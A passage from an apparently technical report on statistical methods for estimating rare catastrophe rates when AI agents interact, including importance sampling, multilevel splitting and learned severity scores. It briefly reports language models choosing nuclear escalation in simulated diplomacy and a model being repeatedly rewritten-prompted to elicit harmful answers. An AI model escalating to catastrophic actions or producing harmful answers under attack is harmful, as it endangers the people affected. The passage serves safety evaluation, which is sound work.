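where B is the variance between partners and W is the average variance among episodes with the same partner. Miller derives the same split for test questions and repeated answers to them, and concludes that repetition stops helping much once W/m is far below B. In the crisis game, B is 0.000076 and W is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.00192. At 80 episodes per partner, W/m is 0.000024, already less than a third of B. Doubling the episodes per partner would reduce the variance by 12%, while doubling the number of partners would halve it, and both require another 1,600 episodes.

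Spreading the original budget over more partners also helps. Testing 59 partners gives a 95% chance of including at least one hair-trigger partner. Running 27 episodes with each takes 1,593 episodes in total, about the same as before, but doubles the effective sample to 800. If setting up a partner takes no resources, the best plan is to use a new one for every episode. If it takes as many resources as c episodes, running m = √(cW/B) episodes per partner gives the lowest variance for a given budget. When c is 100, m is about 50. The evaluator has to guess W and B or estimate them from a pilot, which will be unreliable if catastrophes are rare.

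Running more episodes with each partner is better than adding partners when the evaluator cares about those specific partners, not a larger population they were sampled from. A company may know which five systems its agent will deal with, or an evaluator may want the catastrophe rate against one suspicious partner. A hair-trigger partner needs 74 episodes for a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, so a few episodes without one are weak evidence that a partner is safe. The same reasoning applies to scenarios and prompts, since 80 runs of one crisis scenario provide little information about other scenarios.

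### From one episode to many encounters

A low rate per episode can still mean a high risk in deployment. If encounters are independent and each has catastrophe rate p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the crisis game's catastrophe rate of 0.2% per encounter, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% over 100 encounters, passes 50% at 347, and reaches 86% at 1,000. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 encounters requires a rate of about 0.001% per encounter. Plain sampling would need roughly 300,000 episodes without a catastrophe to show a rate that low.

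Putting an upper bound into this formula gives another upper bound, which is easy to mistake for a forecast. The 3.7% bound from 80 clean episodes becomes a 98% bound over 100 encounters, when the true figure is 18%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such deliberately cautious bounds can make later predictions and decisions worse. They recommend stating a prior belief about the rate and carrying the full range of uncertainty into those predictions and decisions.

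Encounters are not independent if the tested agent keeps meeting the same partner. Suppose it draws one partner at the start and keeps that partner for all 1,000 encounters. The chance of at least one catastrophe then falls from 86% to 5%, which is the chance of drawing a hair-trigger partner. The expected number of catastrophes is still two, provided the parties can start again after each one, but it now combines a 95% chance of none with a 5% chance of about 40.

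The formula can also understate the danger, for example when one crisis leaves both sides on higher alert for the next. It is a valid upper limit only if the rate stays at or below p after every possible run of encounters without a catastrophe. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition to bound the chance that a single agent completes a dangerous task in several steps, and shows that a limit on the average is not enough. If each of two steps succeeds 1% of the time and the same hidden factor decides both, the agent completes both steps 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the steps were independent. A shared factor could also make two safeguards against accidental war fail together.

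Their results also depend heavily on what carries over between attempts. In one example, an agent fails all ten test attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the evaluator can conclude with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that limit holds for only ten attempts. For agents that meet repeatedly, the evaluator would similarly need to know whether relations return to normal after a crisis or stay one step closer to war.

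## Oversampling dangerous encounters and correcting with weights

In the crisis game, plain sampling runs 95% of episodes with partners who never cause a catastrophe. Importance sampling runs more episodes with the hair-trigger partners, then weights the results to correct for the excess. This can cut the number of episodes needed tenfold or more, but it relies on a guess about which encounters are dangerous, and a bad guess can produce a worse estimate than plain sampling.

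### Weights in the crisis game

The evaluator starts by choosing a proposal distribution, which is the mix of encounters to run in place of the reference distribution. Let q(x) be the share of encounter x in the reference distribution, as before, and g(x) its share in the proposal. Every episode then gets a weight:

w(x) = q(x) / g(x).

The estimated catastrophe rate is the total weight of the episodes that ended in catastrophe, divided by the number of episodes.

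Suppose the proposal draws a hair-trigger partner half the time. Episodes against hair-trigger partners get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and all others get 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. In a test of 2,000 episodes, about 1,000 are against hair-trigger partners, and about 40 of those end in mutual destruction. Each counts as a tenth of a catastrophe, so the estimate is 40 × 0.1 / 2,000 = 0.002, which is the correct rate.

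The estimate is right on average because the weight cancels the oversampling. If r(x) is the catastrophe rate in encounter x, the expected estimate is

Σ g(x) × w(x) × r(x) = Σ q(x) × r(x) = p.

The cancellation works only if the proposal g(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur and can end in an accident. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states this condition for simulated overtaking.

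The variance of the estimate from n episodes is

(Σ q(x)² × r(x) / g(x) − p²) / n.

With hair-trigger partners in half the episodes, the part in brackets is 0.05² × 0.04 / 0.5 − 0.002² = 0.000196. Under plain sampling it is 0.001996, about ten times as large.

| Episodes against hair-trigger partners | Weight of those episodes | Weight of all others | Episodes needed for a standard error of 10% of the rate |
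|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 | 49,900 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 4,900 |
| 100% | 0.05 | None run | 2,400 |

Drawing only hair-trigger partners is the most efficient choice here, reducing the number of episodes needed about twentyfold. But the estimate is correct only because we set the catastrophe rate for ordinary partners to zero. If 0.1% of episodes against ordinary partners also ended in mutual destruction, the true rate would be 0.295%, but testing only against hair-trigger partners would still give an estimate of about 0.2%, however many episodes we ran.

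### How far to oversample

The new source of catastrophes removes most of the saving, even when the test includes both kinds of partner. Drawing hair-trigger partners half the time now takes 22,900 episodes to reach a standard error of 10%, compared with 33,800 under plain sampling. Catastrophes against ordinary partners are rare, but each has a weight of 1.9, 19 times the weight of a catastrophe against a hair-trigger partner, so the estimate jumps whenever one occurs.

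The best proposal follows from the variance formula. One more episode of encounter x reduces the variance in proportion to q(x)² × r(x) / g(x)². The total is lowest when no encounter offers a better return than another, which happens when

g(x) is proportional to q(x) × √r(x).

Uesato and colleagues prove this rule for agents whose failures are partly random. Under the rule, an evaluator running the altered crisis game would draw hair-trigger partners a quarter of the time.

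| Episodes against hair-trigger partners | Average estimate | Episodes needed for a standard error of 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (plain sampling) | 0.295% | 33,800 |
| 25% (square-root rule) | 0.295% | 18,300 |
| 50% | 0.295% | 22,900 |
| 68% (in proportion to danger) | 0.295% | 33,800 |
| 100% | 0.2% | No number is enough |

Oversampling in direct proportion to the danger, r(x), instead of its square root gives exactly the same variance as plain sampling, as long as every encounter carries some risk. The large weights on the safer encounters cancel the gain on the dangerous ones.

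### Failure predictors

The evaluator needs a way to tell which encounters are dangerous, because real partners aren't labeled "hair-trigger". For learned agents, Uesato and colleagues train a failure predictor, a neural network f that takes an episode's starting conditions and outputs the probability that the agent will fail. Running the predictor takes far less computation than running an episode, so it can screen thousands of starting conditions.

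Training it is harder, because a reliable agent provides almost no failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues used records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed far more often during training. The predictor also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so that it could distinguish weak versions from strong ones. The estimation then works as follows:

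1. Draw a starting condition from the reference distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f. Otherwise, discard it and draw another.
3. Run the agent from the condition that was kept. If it fails, add 1/√f to a running total.
4. After the last episode, divide the total by the number of episodes. Multiply the result by the average of √f over many fresh draws from the reference distribution.

The last step uses only the predictor and requires no further episodes. Doubling f everywhere would leave the estimate unchanged, because the factor cancels between steps 3 and 4. The predictor therefore has to get the relative danger of different starting conditions right, but not the overall failure rate.

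Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The starting condition was the track's shape for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid.

| Task | Plain sampling | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Humanoid: find one failure (median of five agents) | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
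| Car: estimate the rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

The predictor reduces the number of runs needed much more for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate. To find a failure, the evaluator can use the predictor to screen thousands of starting conditions and run only the one that looks worst. An estimate has to cover every way the agent fails, including those to which the predictor assigns a low probability.

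### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar situations to its weaker predecessors, only less often. Uesato and colleagues checked the method's estimates against millions of plain episodes, and their accuracy is good evidence that this assumption held in both tasks. They also tried simply replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid this found a failure in 10,000 episodes, but for one of the five humanoids the old failures no longer caused any, although the agent still fell from other poses. An agent can learn to handle the particular cases it once failed without becoming safe in general. A predictor that generalises across poses can still find the remaining failures, but not if the final agent fails in an entirely new way.

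That risk is probably greater with interacting agents, because a change in the tested agent can change which partners are dangerous. Suppose an early version was so aggressive that it started wars in 4% of episodes with ordinary partners, while hair-trigger partners deterred it, so that only 0.1% of episodes with them ended in catastrophe. The final version has the same rates as in the original crisis game. An evaluator using a predictor trained on the early version would oversample the wrong partners. Hair-trigger partners would appear in 0.8% of episodes instead of 5%, and each catastrophe would have a weight of 6. Reaching a standard error of 10% would take about 303,000 episodes, six times as many as plain sampling. A test of 1,500 episodes would have a 61% chance of showing no catastrophes, compared with 5% under plain sampling.

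Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided test, and using the plain estimate if the plain sample contains several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes. Another safeguard is to mix the reference distribution into the proposal. If half the encounters come from the reference distribution, no weight can exceed 2, however inaccurate the predictor is.

### Partners as part of the starting condition

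Uesato and colleagues tested single agents. In the crisis game, the starting condition would include the partner's identity, the initial alert level and whether there is a deadline. The predictor would need some description of each partner, such as its behaviour in earlier tests, to make predictions about partners that were not in its training data.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the method with interacting agents in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They placed a tested car among five others on a simulated highway and trained the other cars' policies to imitate human drivers in real traffic data. Each episode began with a random draw of positions, speeds and 404 parameters of the neural network that drove the other cars. The severity score was the shortest time to collision during the episode.

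They found their proposal with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of episodes, shifts the proposal towards the most dangerous ones, and repeats. In episodes drawn from the resulting proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it were 20% faster. The proposal produced dangerous episodes 3 to 10 times as often as plain sampling and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold.

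The real gains are smaller, because these figures leave out the episodes used to search for the proposal. For the simpler of the two driving systems, the search took 500,000 episodes and the estimate only 100,000. The search is worthwhile if the evaluator can reuse the proposal, for instance on later versions of the same system. The proposal may also have missed some dangerous encounters. At one threshold, the weighted estimate was 0.108%, while 1.3 million plain episodes gave 0.133%, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

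### Altering the model itself

Choosing the starting condition does not help if the danger comes from a rare random choice during the episode. Researchers who test language models have this problem, because a model may answer the same question safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. They usually sample responses from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

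*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the copy by shifting the model's internal activations as it runs. The paper reports estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling overall. The evidence is weakest for the rarest responses. The plain estimates used for comparison came from 10,000 samples per question, so a response with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only once on average. The paper also left out questions where the plain samples contained no harmful responses.

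Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events and had better reference values. They trained the altered copy in small steps. One part of the training objective made the event more likely, and another kept the copy close to the original. Most of their events were harmless, such as a particular word appearing in a short text, because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used over 800 times less computation than plain sampling on average, including the training.

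The advantage shrank or disappeared in other cases. When the text had to contain three given words in any order, the saving was at most elevenfold, since the altered copy had to cover every ordering. For an event with a probability of about one in 390, close to the crisis game's catastrophe rate, the method took about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling, mostly to train the copy. The models were also small, and the texts were at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

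An altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. A reader's comment on *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a post about a related method, gives an example. If the original model's usual insult is "buffoon" and the less safe model's is "numbskull", mixing in the less safe model produces more uses of "numbskull", and the evaluator badly underestimates how often the original model insults people. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this kind of error in tests of insecure code. Reweighting was more accurate than their alternative, an extrapolation, on short expressions that failed in only one way, but its estimates were sometimes far off on longer functions with several kinds of failure.

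All these results concern single models. In a crisis between two language models, replacing either one with an altered copy could make escalation more frequent, but the correction weights would have to account for every decision that copy made.

### Why weights degenerate over many steps

When the evaluator alters action probabilities, an episode's weight is a product with one factor for each decision by each altered agent:

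w = product of (original probability of the action taken / altered probability of the action taken).

Suppose each agent originally escalates in 10% of its decisions, independently of what has happened so far, and the altered version does so in 20%. An escalation multiplies the weight by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and any other action multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Neither factor is extreme, but an episode's weight can be the product of dozens of them.

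The effective sample size measures the damage. It is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

summed over the episodes in the test. If all weights are equal, it equals the number of episodes, and if one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. In a long enough test, it is roughly the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. Each altered decision multiplies that average by 0.1²/0.2 + 0.9²/0.8 = 1.0625.

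| Altered decisions per episode | Weight of an episode with the expected number of escalations | Effective sample size in a long enough test, as a share of the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 55% |
| 40 | 0.17 | 9% |
| 80 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 160 | 0.0008 | 0.006% |

A 40-turn crisis, the longest Payne's rules allowed, has 80 altered decisions if both sides are altered, and would have 160 with four agents. The average weight is still 1 in every row, but in the bottom row a typical weight is below a thousandth, and the average depends on extremely rare episodes with enormous weights. The estimate remains unbiased, but nearly every test of practical size would underestimate the quantity it measured.

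Only catastrophic episodes count towards the catastrophe rate, so the evaluator should also calculate the effective sample size among those episodes alone. In the original crisis game with hair-trigger partners in half the episodes, the effective sample size of the whole test is 55% of the number of episodes. But every catastrophe has the same weight, 0.1, so the effective sample size among catastrophes is 100% of their number, and the estimate of the catastrophe rate is ten times as efficient as under plain sampling.

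A high effective sample size does not prove that the test has covered every kind of catastrophe. In the version where ordinary partners cause a catastrophe in 0.1% of episodes, a typical test of 2,000 episodes has 40 catastrophes with a weight of 0.1 and one with a weight of 1.9. The estimate is (4.0 + 1.9) / 2,000 = 0.295%, which is correct, but the effective sample size among the 41 catastrophes is only 8.7. In 37% of such tests, no catastrophe occurs against an ordinary partner, so the estimate falls to about 0.2% while the effective sample size is the maximum, 40 out of 40. Yang and colleagues make the same point about language models and use the effective sample size only as rough feedback while they train the altered copy.

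### Reweighting partners and starts but not actions

The simplest remedy is to oversample dangerous partners and starting states, then let every agent follow its usual policy. The action probabilities are the same in the numerator and denominator of the weight, so they cancel and leave q(x)/g(x), which is the same whether the crisis lasts 4 turns or 40. This method also works with models that the evaluator can only query, whereas Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals.

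O'Kelly and colleagues took this approach by changing the parameters of the other drivers' policies at the start of an episode, rather than their individual actions. Weights can still degenerate if many parameters change at once. To limit this, the team let the proposal shift the average of each of the 404 network parameters by at most 0.01, which also kept the driving realistic.

If the evaluator must also alter actions, it helps to alter as few as possible. Angell and colleagues describe, but did not test, a version of their method for conversations that alters only the tested model, so the simulated user's probabilities cancel out of the weight. In their experiments on single responses, they could switch back to the original model after the opening tokens, and the weight stayed fixed from then on. In a crisis game, the evaluator could similarly make one partner more aggressive for only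 its first few moves. The evaluator could also raise the probability of an accident on a single turn, since the simulator's designer already knows the original probability.

Reweighting partners requires knowing their shares in the reference distribution. If hair-trigger partners make up 10% of the population instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate of 0.2% is half the true rate, and the test results would not reveal the error. Once the evaluator knows the right shares, they can correct the estimate without running new episodes. The weights become 0.2 for hair-trigger partners and 1.8 for the others, and the same 40 catastrophes in 2,000 episodes give 0.4%.

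A search for adversarial co-players can suggest which new partners to oversample. But choosing partners and starting states doesn't make sampling more efficient if every encounter is equally unlikely to end in catastrophe. The evaluator then has to choose what to sample more heavily during the episodes themselves. Multilevel splitting does this by running more copies of episodes that have already become dangerous, without altering any agent. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to partly written responses.

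## Reaching rare outcomes through stages of rising severity

In multilevel splitting, the evaluator runs ordinary episodes, picks out those that became dangerous, and continues several copies of each. The method doesn't need the correction weights used in importance sampling, which can degenerate over a long episode. But it does need a severity score that rises on the way to the catastrophe, and usually a way to save an episode partway through and resume it from that point.

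### The product formula and the algorithm

Let S be the highest severity score that an episode reaches. The evaluator chooses rising levels L1, L2 and so on up to LK, which is the score at which the catastrophe has occurred. An episode that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

P(catastrophe) = P(S ≥ L1) × P(S ≥ L2, given S ≥ L1) × … × P(S ≥ LK, given S ≥ LK−1).

The algorithm estimates one factor at a time:

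1. Run N episodes from the reference distribution. Record the share that reach L1, and save the complete state of each at the moment it gets there.
2. Draw N states at random from the saved ones, allowing repeats. Continue each with fresh random draws.
3. Record the share that reach the next level, and save their states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last level, then multiply the shares.

Suppose a safer version of the crisis game ends in mutual destruction once in 100,000 episodes. The severity score is the highest rung that the crisis reaches on an escalation ladder from 0 to 5, where 5 is mutual destruction. One episode in ten reaches rung 1, and from each rung one in ten goes on to the next, so the catastrophe rate is 0.1^5, or 10^-5. A test with 1,000 runs per stage might go like this:

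| Stage | Runs start from | Runs reaching the next rung | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The beginning | 104 | 10.4% |
| 2 | Rung 1 | 93 | 0.97% |
| 3 | Rung 2 | 110 | 0.11% |
| 4 | Rung 3 | 97 | 0.010% |
| 5 | Rung 4 | 101 | 0.0010% |

The relative variance of each share is (1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. In the ideal case, the stages are independent and their relative variances add up to about 0.045, which gives a standard error of 21% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million episodes for the same precision. Splitting uses 5,000 runs here, most of which start partway through an episode. The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. For a rate of 10^-10, splitting would need ten stages of 2,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 220 billion episodes.

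In the ideal case, every state saved at a given rung is equally likely to lead to the next rung. Even then, the roughly 100 catastrophes in the last stage descend from only about 31 of the original 1,000 episodes. In practice, some states are more likely than others to lead to the next rung, and their copies inherit those differences. If the differences are large, the number of ancestors can fall to one or two, and the estimate then depends on what happened in those few episodes.

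### Choosing levels and making new episodes

If two levels are too far apart, there may be no runs that get from one to the other, and the estimate is then zero. Evaluators therefore often use the results to set the levels, for instance by placing each new level at the score that the most dangerous tenth of the current runs reached. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), a mathematical study of this approach, calls it both subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting. The approach is awkward to use when the severity scale has few distinct scores, because many runs tie and no threshold separates the top tenth.

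Copying a run and continuing it works when chance plays a part throughout the episode, but if the starting conditions fix everything that follows, the copies all end the same way. In that case, the evaluator can change the starting conditions of a dangerous episode slightly, rerun it from the beginning, and keep the change only if the new episode still reaches the current level. An acceptance rule keeps the new starting conditions in the proportions of the reference distribution. This technique, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, doesn't require saving an episode partway through. But the new episodes tend to resemble the ones they were made from, so the search can miss a kind of catastrophe that none of the early runs came near.

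### Results from simulated traffic

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used the second technique to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. Its simulated highway resembled that of O'Kelly and colleagues, but the starting conditions also included the weather. It used the same severity score, the shortest time to collision, and counted a time below 0.1 seconds as a failure. The failure rate was about one in 10,000 simulations.

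For failures this rare, splitting had about a tenth of the variance of plain sampling with the same number of simulations. Ideal splitting with steps of 0.1 would have had about a seventieth. The gap is probably due in part to modified copies resembling their parents. Plain sampling was better for events more common than about one in 1,000, and the outcome in the original crisis game, at one in 500, is more common than that. Splitting that game into three equal steps would ideally take about 6,200 runs for a standard error of 10%, instead of 49,900, but this traffic test suggests that the real saving could be much smaller or disappear.

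Several road users interacted in these simulations, so the result is closer to a multi-agent one than most. Many of the failures still began with one car's vision system, which performed poorly in direct sunlight and heavy rain.

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) instead copied runs and continued them. They wrote traffic rules in a formal language for statements about time, such as "always keep a safe distance, except for a few seconds after another car cuts in". A program called a temporal monitor calculated how far the car was from breaking the rule at every moment, and they used this distance as the severity score. Each test began with 250 runs. Each stage replaced the 25 safest with copies of more dangerous runs, restarted from the moment those runs crossed the current threshold.

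| Traffic rule | Violation rate in 100,000 plain runs | Splitting, average of five tests | 250 plain runs, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0% |

The first three estimates are good, but the comparison with 250 plain runs makes the method look more efficient than it is, because getting down to 0.2% at 25 replacements per stage takes about 59 stages and nearly 1,500 partial reruns. The fourth estimate is about seven times too high. Its reference value is also uncertain, since 0.0048% of 100,000 runs is only about five violations, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap. For this rule, replacing too many or too few runs per stage also caused frequent "extinctions",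 in which all runs had the same score and none was left to copy.

The other vehicles in this experiment followed fixed paths, and the only randomness was noise in the tested car's sensors. The results therefore show that splitting can handle a complex severity score, but not that it works when other agents respond. Innes and Ramamoorthy expect the method to also work with random traffic behaviour.

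### Results from language models

Small changes to the starting conditions are harder to make when those conditions are text, because replacing one word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this problem by changing a model's internal activations slightly instead. Their estimates are for a mathematical approximation of the activations that real inputs produce, so they are biased if the approximation is poor. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on very small models.

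*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's responses. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a second, surrogate model. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts. The severity score was either the length of the response or how repetitive it was, and the extreme event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens or one that was almost entirely repetition.

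If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts trigger the event, RareTrap reports that share and stops without splitting. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. The other 24 took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. In one of the rarer results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort exceeded 20,000 tokens on about one prompt in 3,000. Estimating that rate took 3,700 evaluations, with levels at 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens.

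These probabilities describe artificial prompts, not what users write. The prompts depend on the surrogate, and switching surrogates changed one model's probability of an overlong response from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common basis for comparing models, not as forecasts for deployment. They checked the method against plain sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed, but they did not validate much rarer probabilities. They also warn that tied scores can bias the result.

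Each of these tests involved a single model. For interacting agents, the random numbers would have to determine the partner and scenario as well as the prompt. Most of the tested models also gave the same response every time they received the same prompt, whereas two agents that choose their moves partly at random could escalate in one run and make peace in the next. The evaluator would therefore have to fix the random seeds or treat them as part of the starting conditions.

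### Learning the severity score

There may be no known way to score how close a case is to catastrophe. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from labelled examples. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. In a test on images of handwritten digits, small random changes caused a misclassification 0.40% of the time. The learned scores reproduced this rate almost exactly, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.96%.

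They also estimated how often a language model gives a harmful answer when a second model keeps rewriting its request to get one. Here the ruler identified a substitute event, a case that looks like a failure, and they corrected its probability using labelled data:

P(failure) = P(substitute) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of substitute events that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the substitute catches. In the original crisis game, the substitute might be "both sides put their missiles on alert". If this happens in 1% of episodes, 15% of those episodes end in mutual destruction (precision), and 75% of all cases of mutual destruction pass through this stage (recall), the rate of mutual destruction is 0.01 × 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2%.

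The correction is valid only for the population that supplied the labels. When Wang and colleagues applied theirs to a different style of attack, the error was about 42%, and refitting reduced it to 2.9%. An evaluator would also have to refit the correction for a new partner population. If new partners more often attack without an alert and recall drops to 30%, the true rate in the example is 0.5%, but the old correction still gives 0.2%.

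The language-model result is weaker evidence about rare events than it appears. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang and colleagues made the event rare by multiplying this rate by the small fraction of users they assumed to be attackers. The average error of 2.6% is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the reference values, which is about 28% either way. Although the attacker and its target interact, a harmful answer is a failure of one model, not a joint catastrophe. Learning a score for joint catastrophes would require labelled examples of them, perhaps from weaker agents or a search for adversarial partners.

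Wang and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption about each stage's estimates, the overall estimate is at most 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence. This bound limits overestimates but not underestimates, which usually worry a safety evaluator more.

### Catastrophes that skip the ladder

Splitting doesn't reduce the number of runs needed if the catastrophe comes in a single jump from a calm state. Suppose that in the safer crisis game, one episode in 100,000 also goes straight from rung 0 to mutual destruction, which raises the true rate to 2 × 10^-5. With 1,000 runs in the first stage, 99% of tests contain no jump and give an estimate of about 10^-5, half the true rate. The other 1% contain one jump and give an estimate of around 0.1%, 50 times too high. The estimate is still right on average but wrong in almost every individual test.

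Some evidence suggests that language models escalate abruptly. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations, all run by the same model, over 14 turns. They weighted each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and averaged the nations' total scores each turn. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this average rose by more than 50% in a single turn, at times that were hard to predict. In the scenario with no initial conflict, nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of all actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none.

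The average can jump without a catastrophe. GPT-4 took no violent action in that scenario, so its jumps there came from milder actions. Rivera and colleagues ran only ten simulations per model and scenario, with models that are now old. Their results justify checking newer models for jumps, but they do not show how often a war would start without warning.

To check whether crises skip severity levels, the evaluator can tabulate how many levels each crisis climbs per turn in ordinary episodes, and record the level just before every catastrophe that occurs in any test. If many catastrophes start from low levels, more runs per stage will help little, but a score that detects earlier signs might help, such as one based on the agents' forecasts of each other's next move. If the jumps come from a known source, such as a simulated accident, the evaluator can use importance sampling to estimate the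 probability of catastrophe from that source separately.

### Scores that rank episodes wrongly

A score can also rise steadily and still favour the wrong episodes. Suppose that in the original crisis game, ordinary partners issue threats in 20% of episodes but always back down. Hair-trigger partners issue threats in only 4%, and all of those episodes end in mutual destruction. An evaluator who uses threats as the first level will save about 190 states with ordinary partners and 2 with hair-trigger partners from the first 1,000 episodes, so nearly all the copies will start from threats that come to nothing. The estimate is zero in 14% of tests, about the same as for plain sampling with 1,000 episodes, although the evaluator has run 2,000.

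*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* directly tests how the choice of score affects efficiency. The method groups partly written responses by score at regular checkpoints, copies those in sparse groups, removes some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights to compensate. The estimate is correct on average with any score, but efficiency varied widely when the researchers estimated how often a small model's stories turn toxic, which has a probability of about 1 in 80,000. With a random score, the method was about a fifth as efficient as plain sampling, and 91% of tests gave an estimate of zero. With the toxicity score that defined the event, it was about two-fifths as efficient as plain sampling, presumably because the first few words of a story are a poor guide to how it will end. Using the model's internal activations early on and the toxicity score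 later made the method twice as efficient as plain sampling in two versions and equally efficient in a third.

The ideal score would be the probability that the episode ends in catastrophe, given everything that has happened so far. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating it is as hard as the original problem, because the score at the start of the episode is the catastrophe rate. When the failure is a yes-or-no event, such as an agent deleting an important database, the evaluator has to find the intermediate levels in the agent's earlier steps.

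An evaluator can detect a bad score by tracing the final catastrophes back to their ancestors. In the example with threats, a typical test ends with about ten catastrophes, all descended from two original episodes. The evaluator should also repeat the whole procedure several times with new seeds. If the estimates vary much more than the ideal formula predicts, the states within a level probably differ in ways that the score does not capture. The weighted-ensemble paper also divides the variance among the checkpoints, which shows where a score performs badly.

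### Episodes that cannot be saved and copied

To continue a crisis from the middle, the evaluator has to restore everything that affects what happens next, including each agent's memory and private messages. Many simulators don't support this. If a language model runs on a company's servers, the evaluator can often resend the conversation so far, but the model may also have relied on hidden reasoning that the evaluator never receives. In Eshra and colleagues' tests, nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the length limit consisted entirely of hidden reasoning.

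A simple check is to save ordinary episodes at random moments, continue them from the saved copies, and compare the results with uninterrupted episodes. If the restored episodes reach the next stage more or less often, something is missing from the saved state. The evaluator can then try rerunning each episode from the beginning, using the same random seeds up to the branching point and new ones after it. This works only if identical seeds always produce identical episodes. Norden and colleagues had to run OpenPilot's control components in a fixed order to make their simulations more repeatable.

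### Milestones and the wrong starting states

Evaluators of language-model agents sometimes use a simpler method that resembles splitting. They divide a long task into milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. The product is correct only if the agent starts each stage from the states that real runs reach. A state the evaluator writes by hand may be easier or harder to continue from.

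When agents interact, that state includes the partner. Suppose that in the original crisis game, hair-trigger partners reach high alert in 40% of episodes, and 10% of those episodes end in mutual destruction. Suppose also that ordinary partners reach high alert in 2% of episodes and always back down.

| Quantity | Starting from saved episodes | Starting with a newly drawn partner |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reach high alert | 3.9% | 3.9% |
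| Hair-trigger partners at high alert | 51% | 5% |
| Episodes at high alert that end in mutual destruction | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Estimated catastrophe rate | 0.2% | 0.02% |

An evaluator who sets up a high-alert crisis and draws a new partner for it underestimates the rate tenfold. Both factors are measured accurately, but the second is measured on the wrong population. Reaching high alert is evidence that the partner is hair-trigger, and drawing a new partner discards that evidence.

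Milestones can also exclude valid routes to the same outcome. If a quarter of wars start without an ultimatum, an evaluator who requires an ultimatum as the first milestone will miss those wars, no matter how many runs the test includes. Splitting avoids this error if each level is defined as "this severe or worse", because a run that jumps straight to war still counts as having passed the lower levels.

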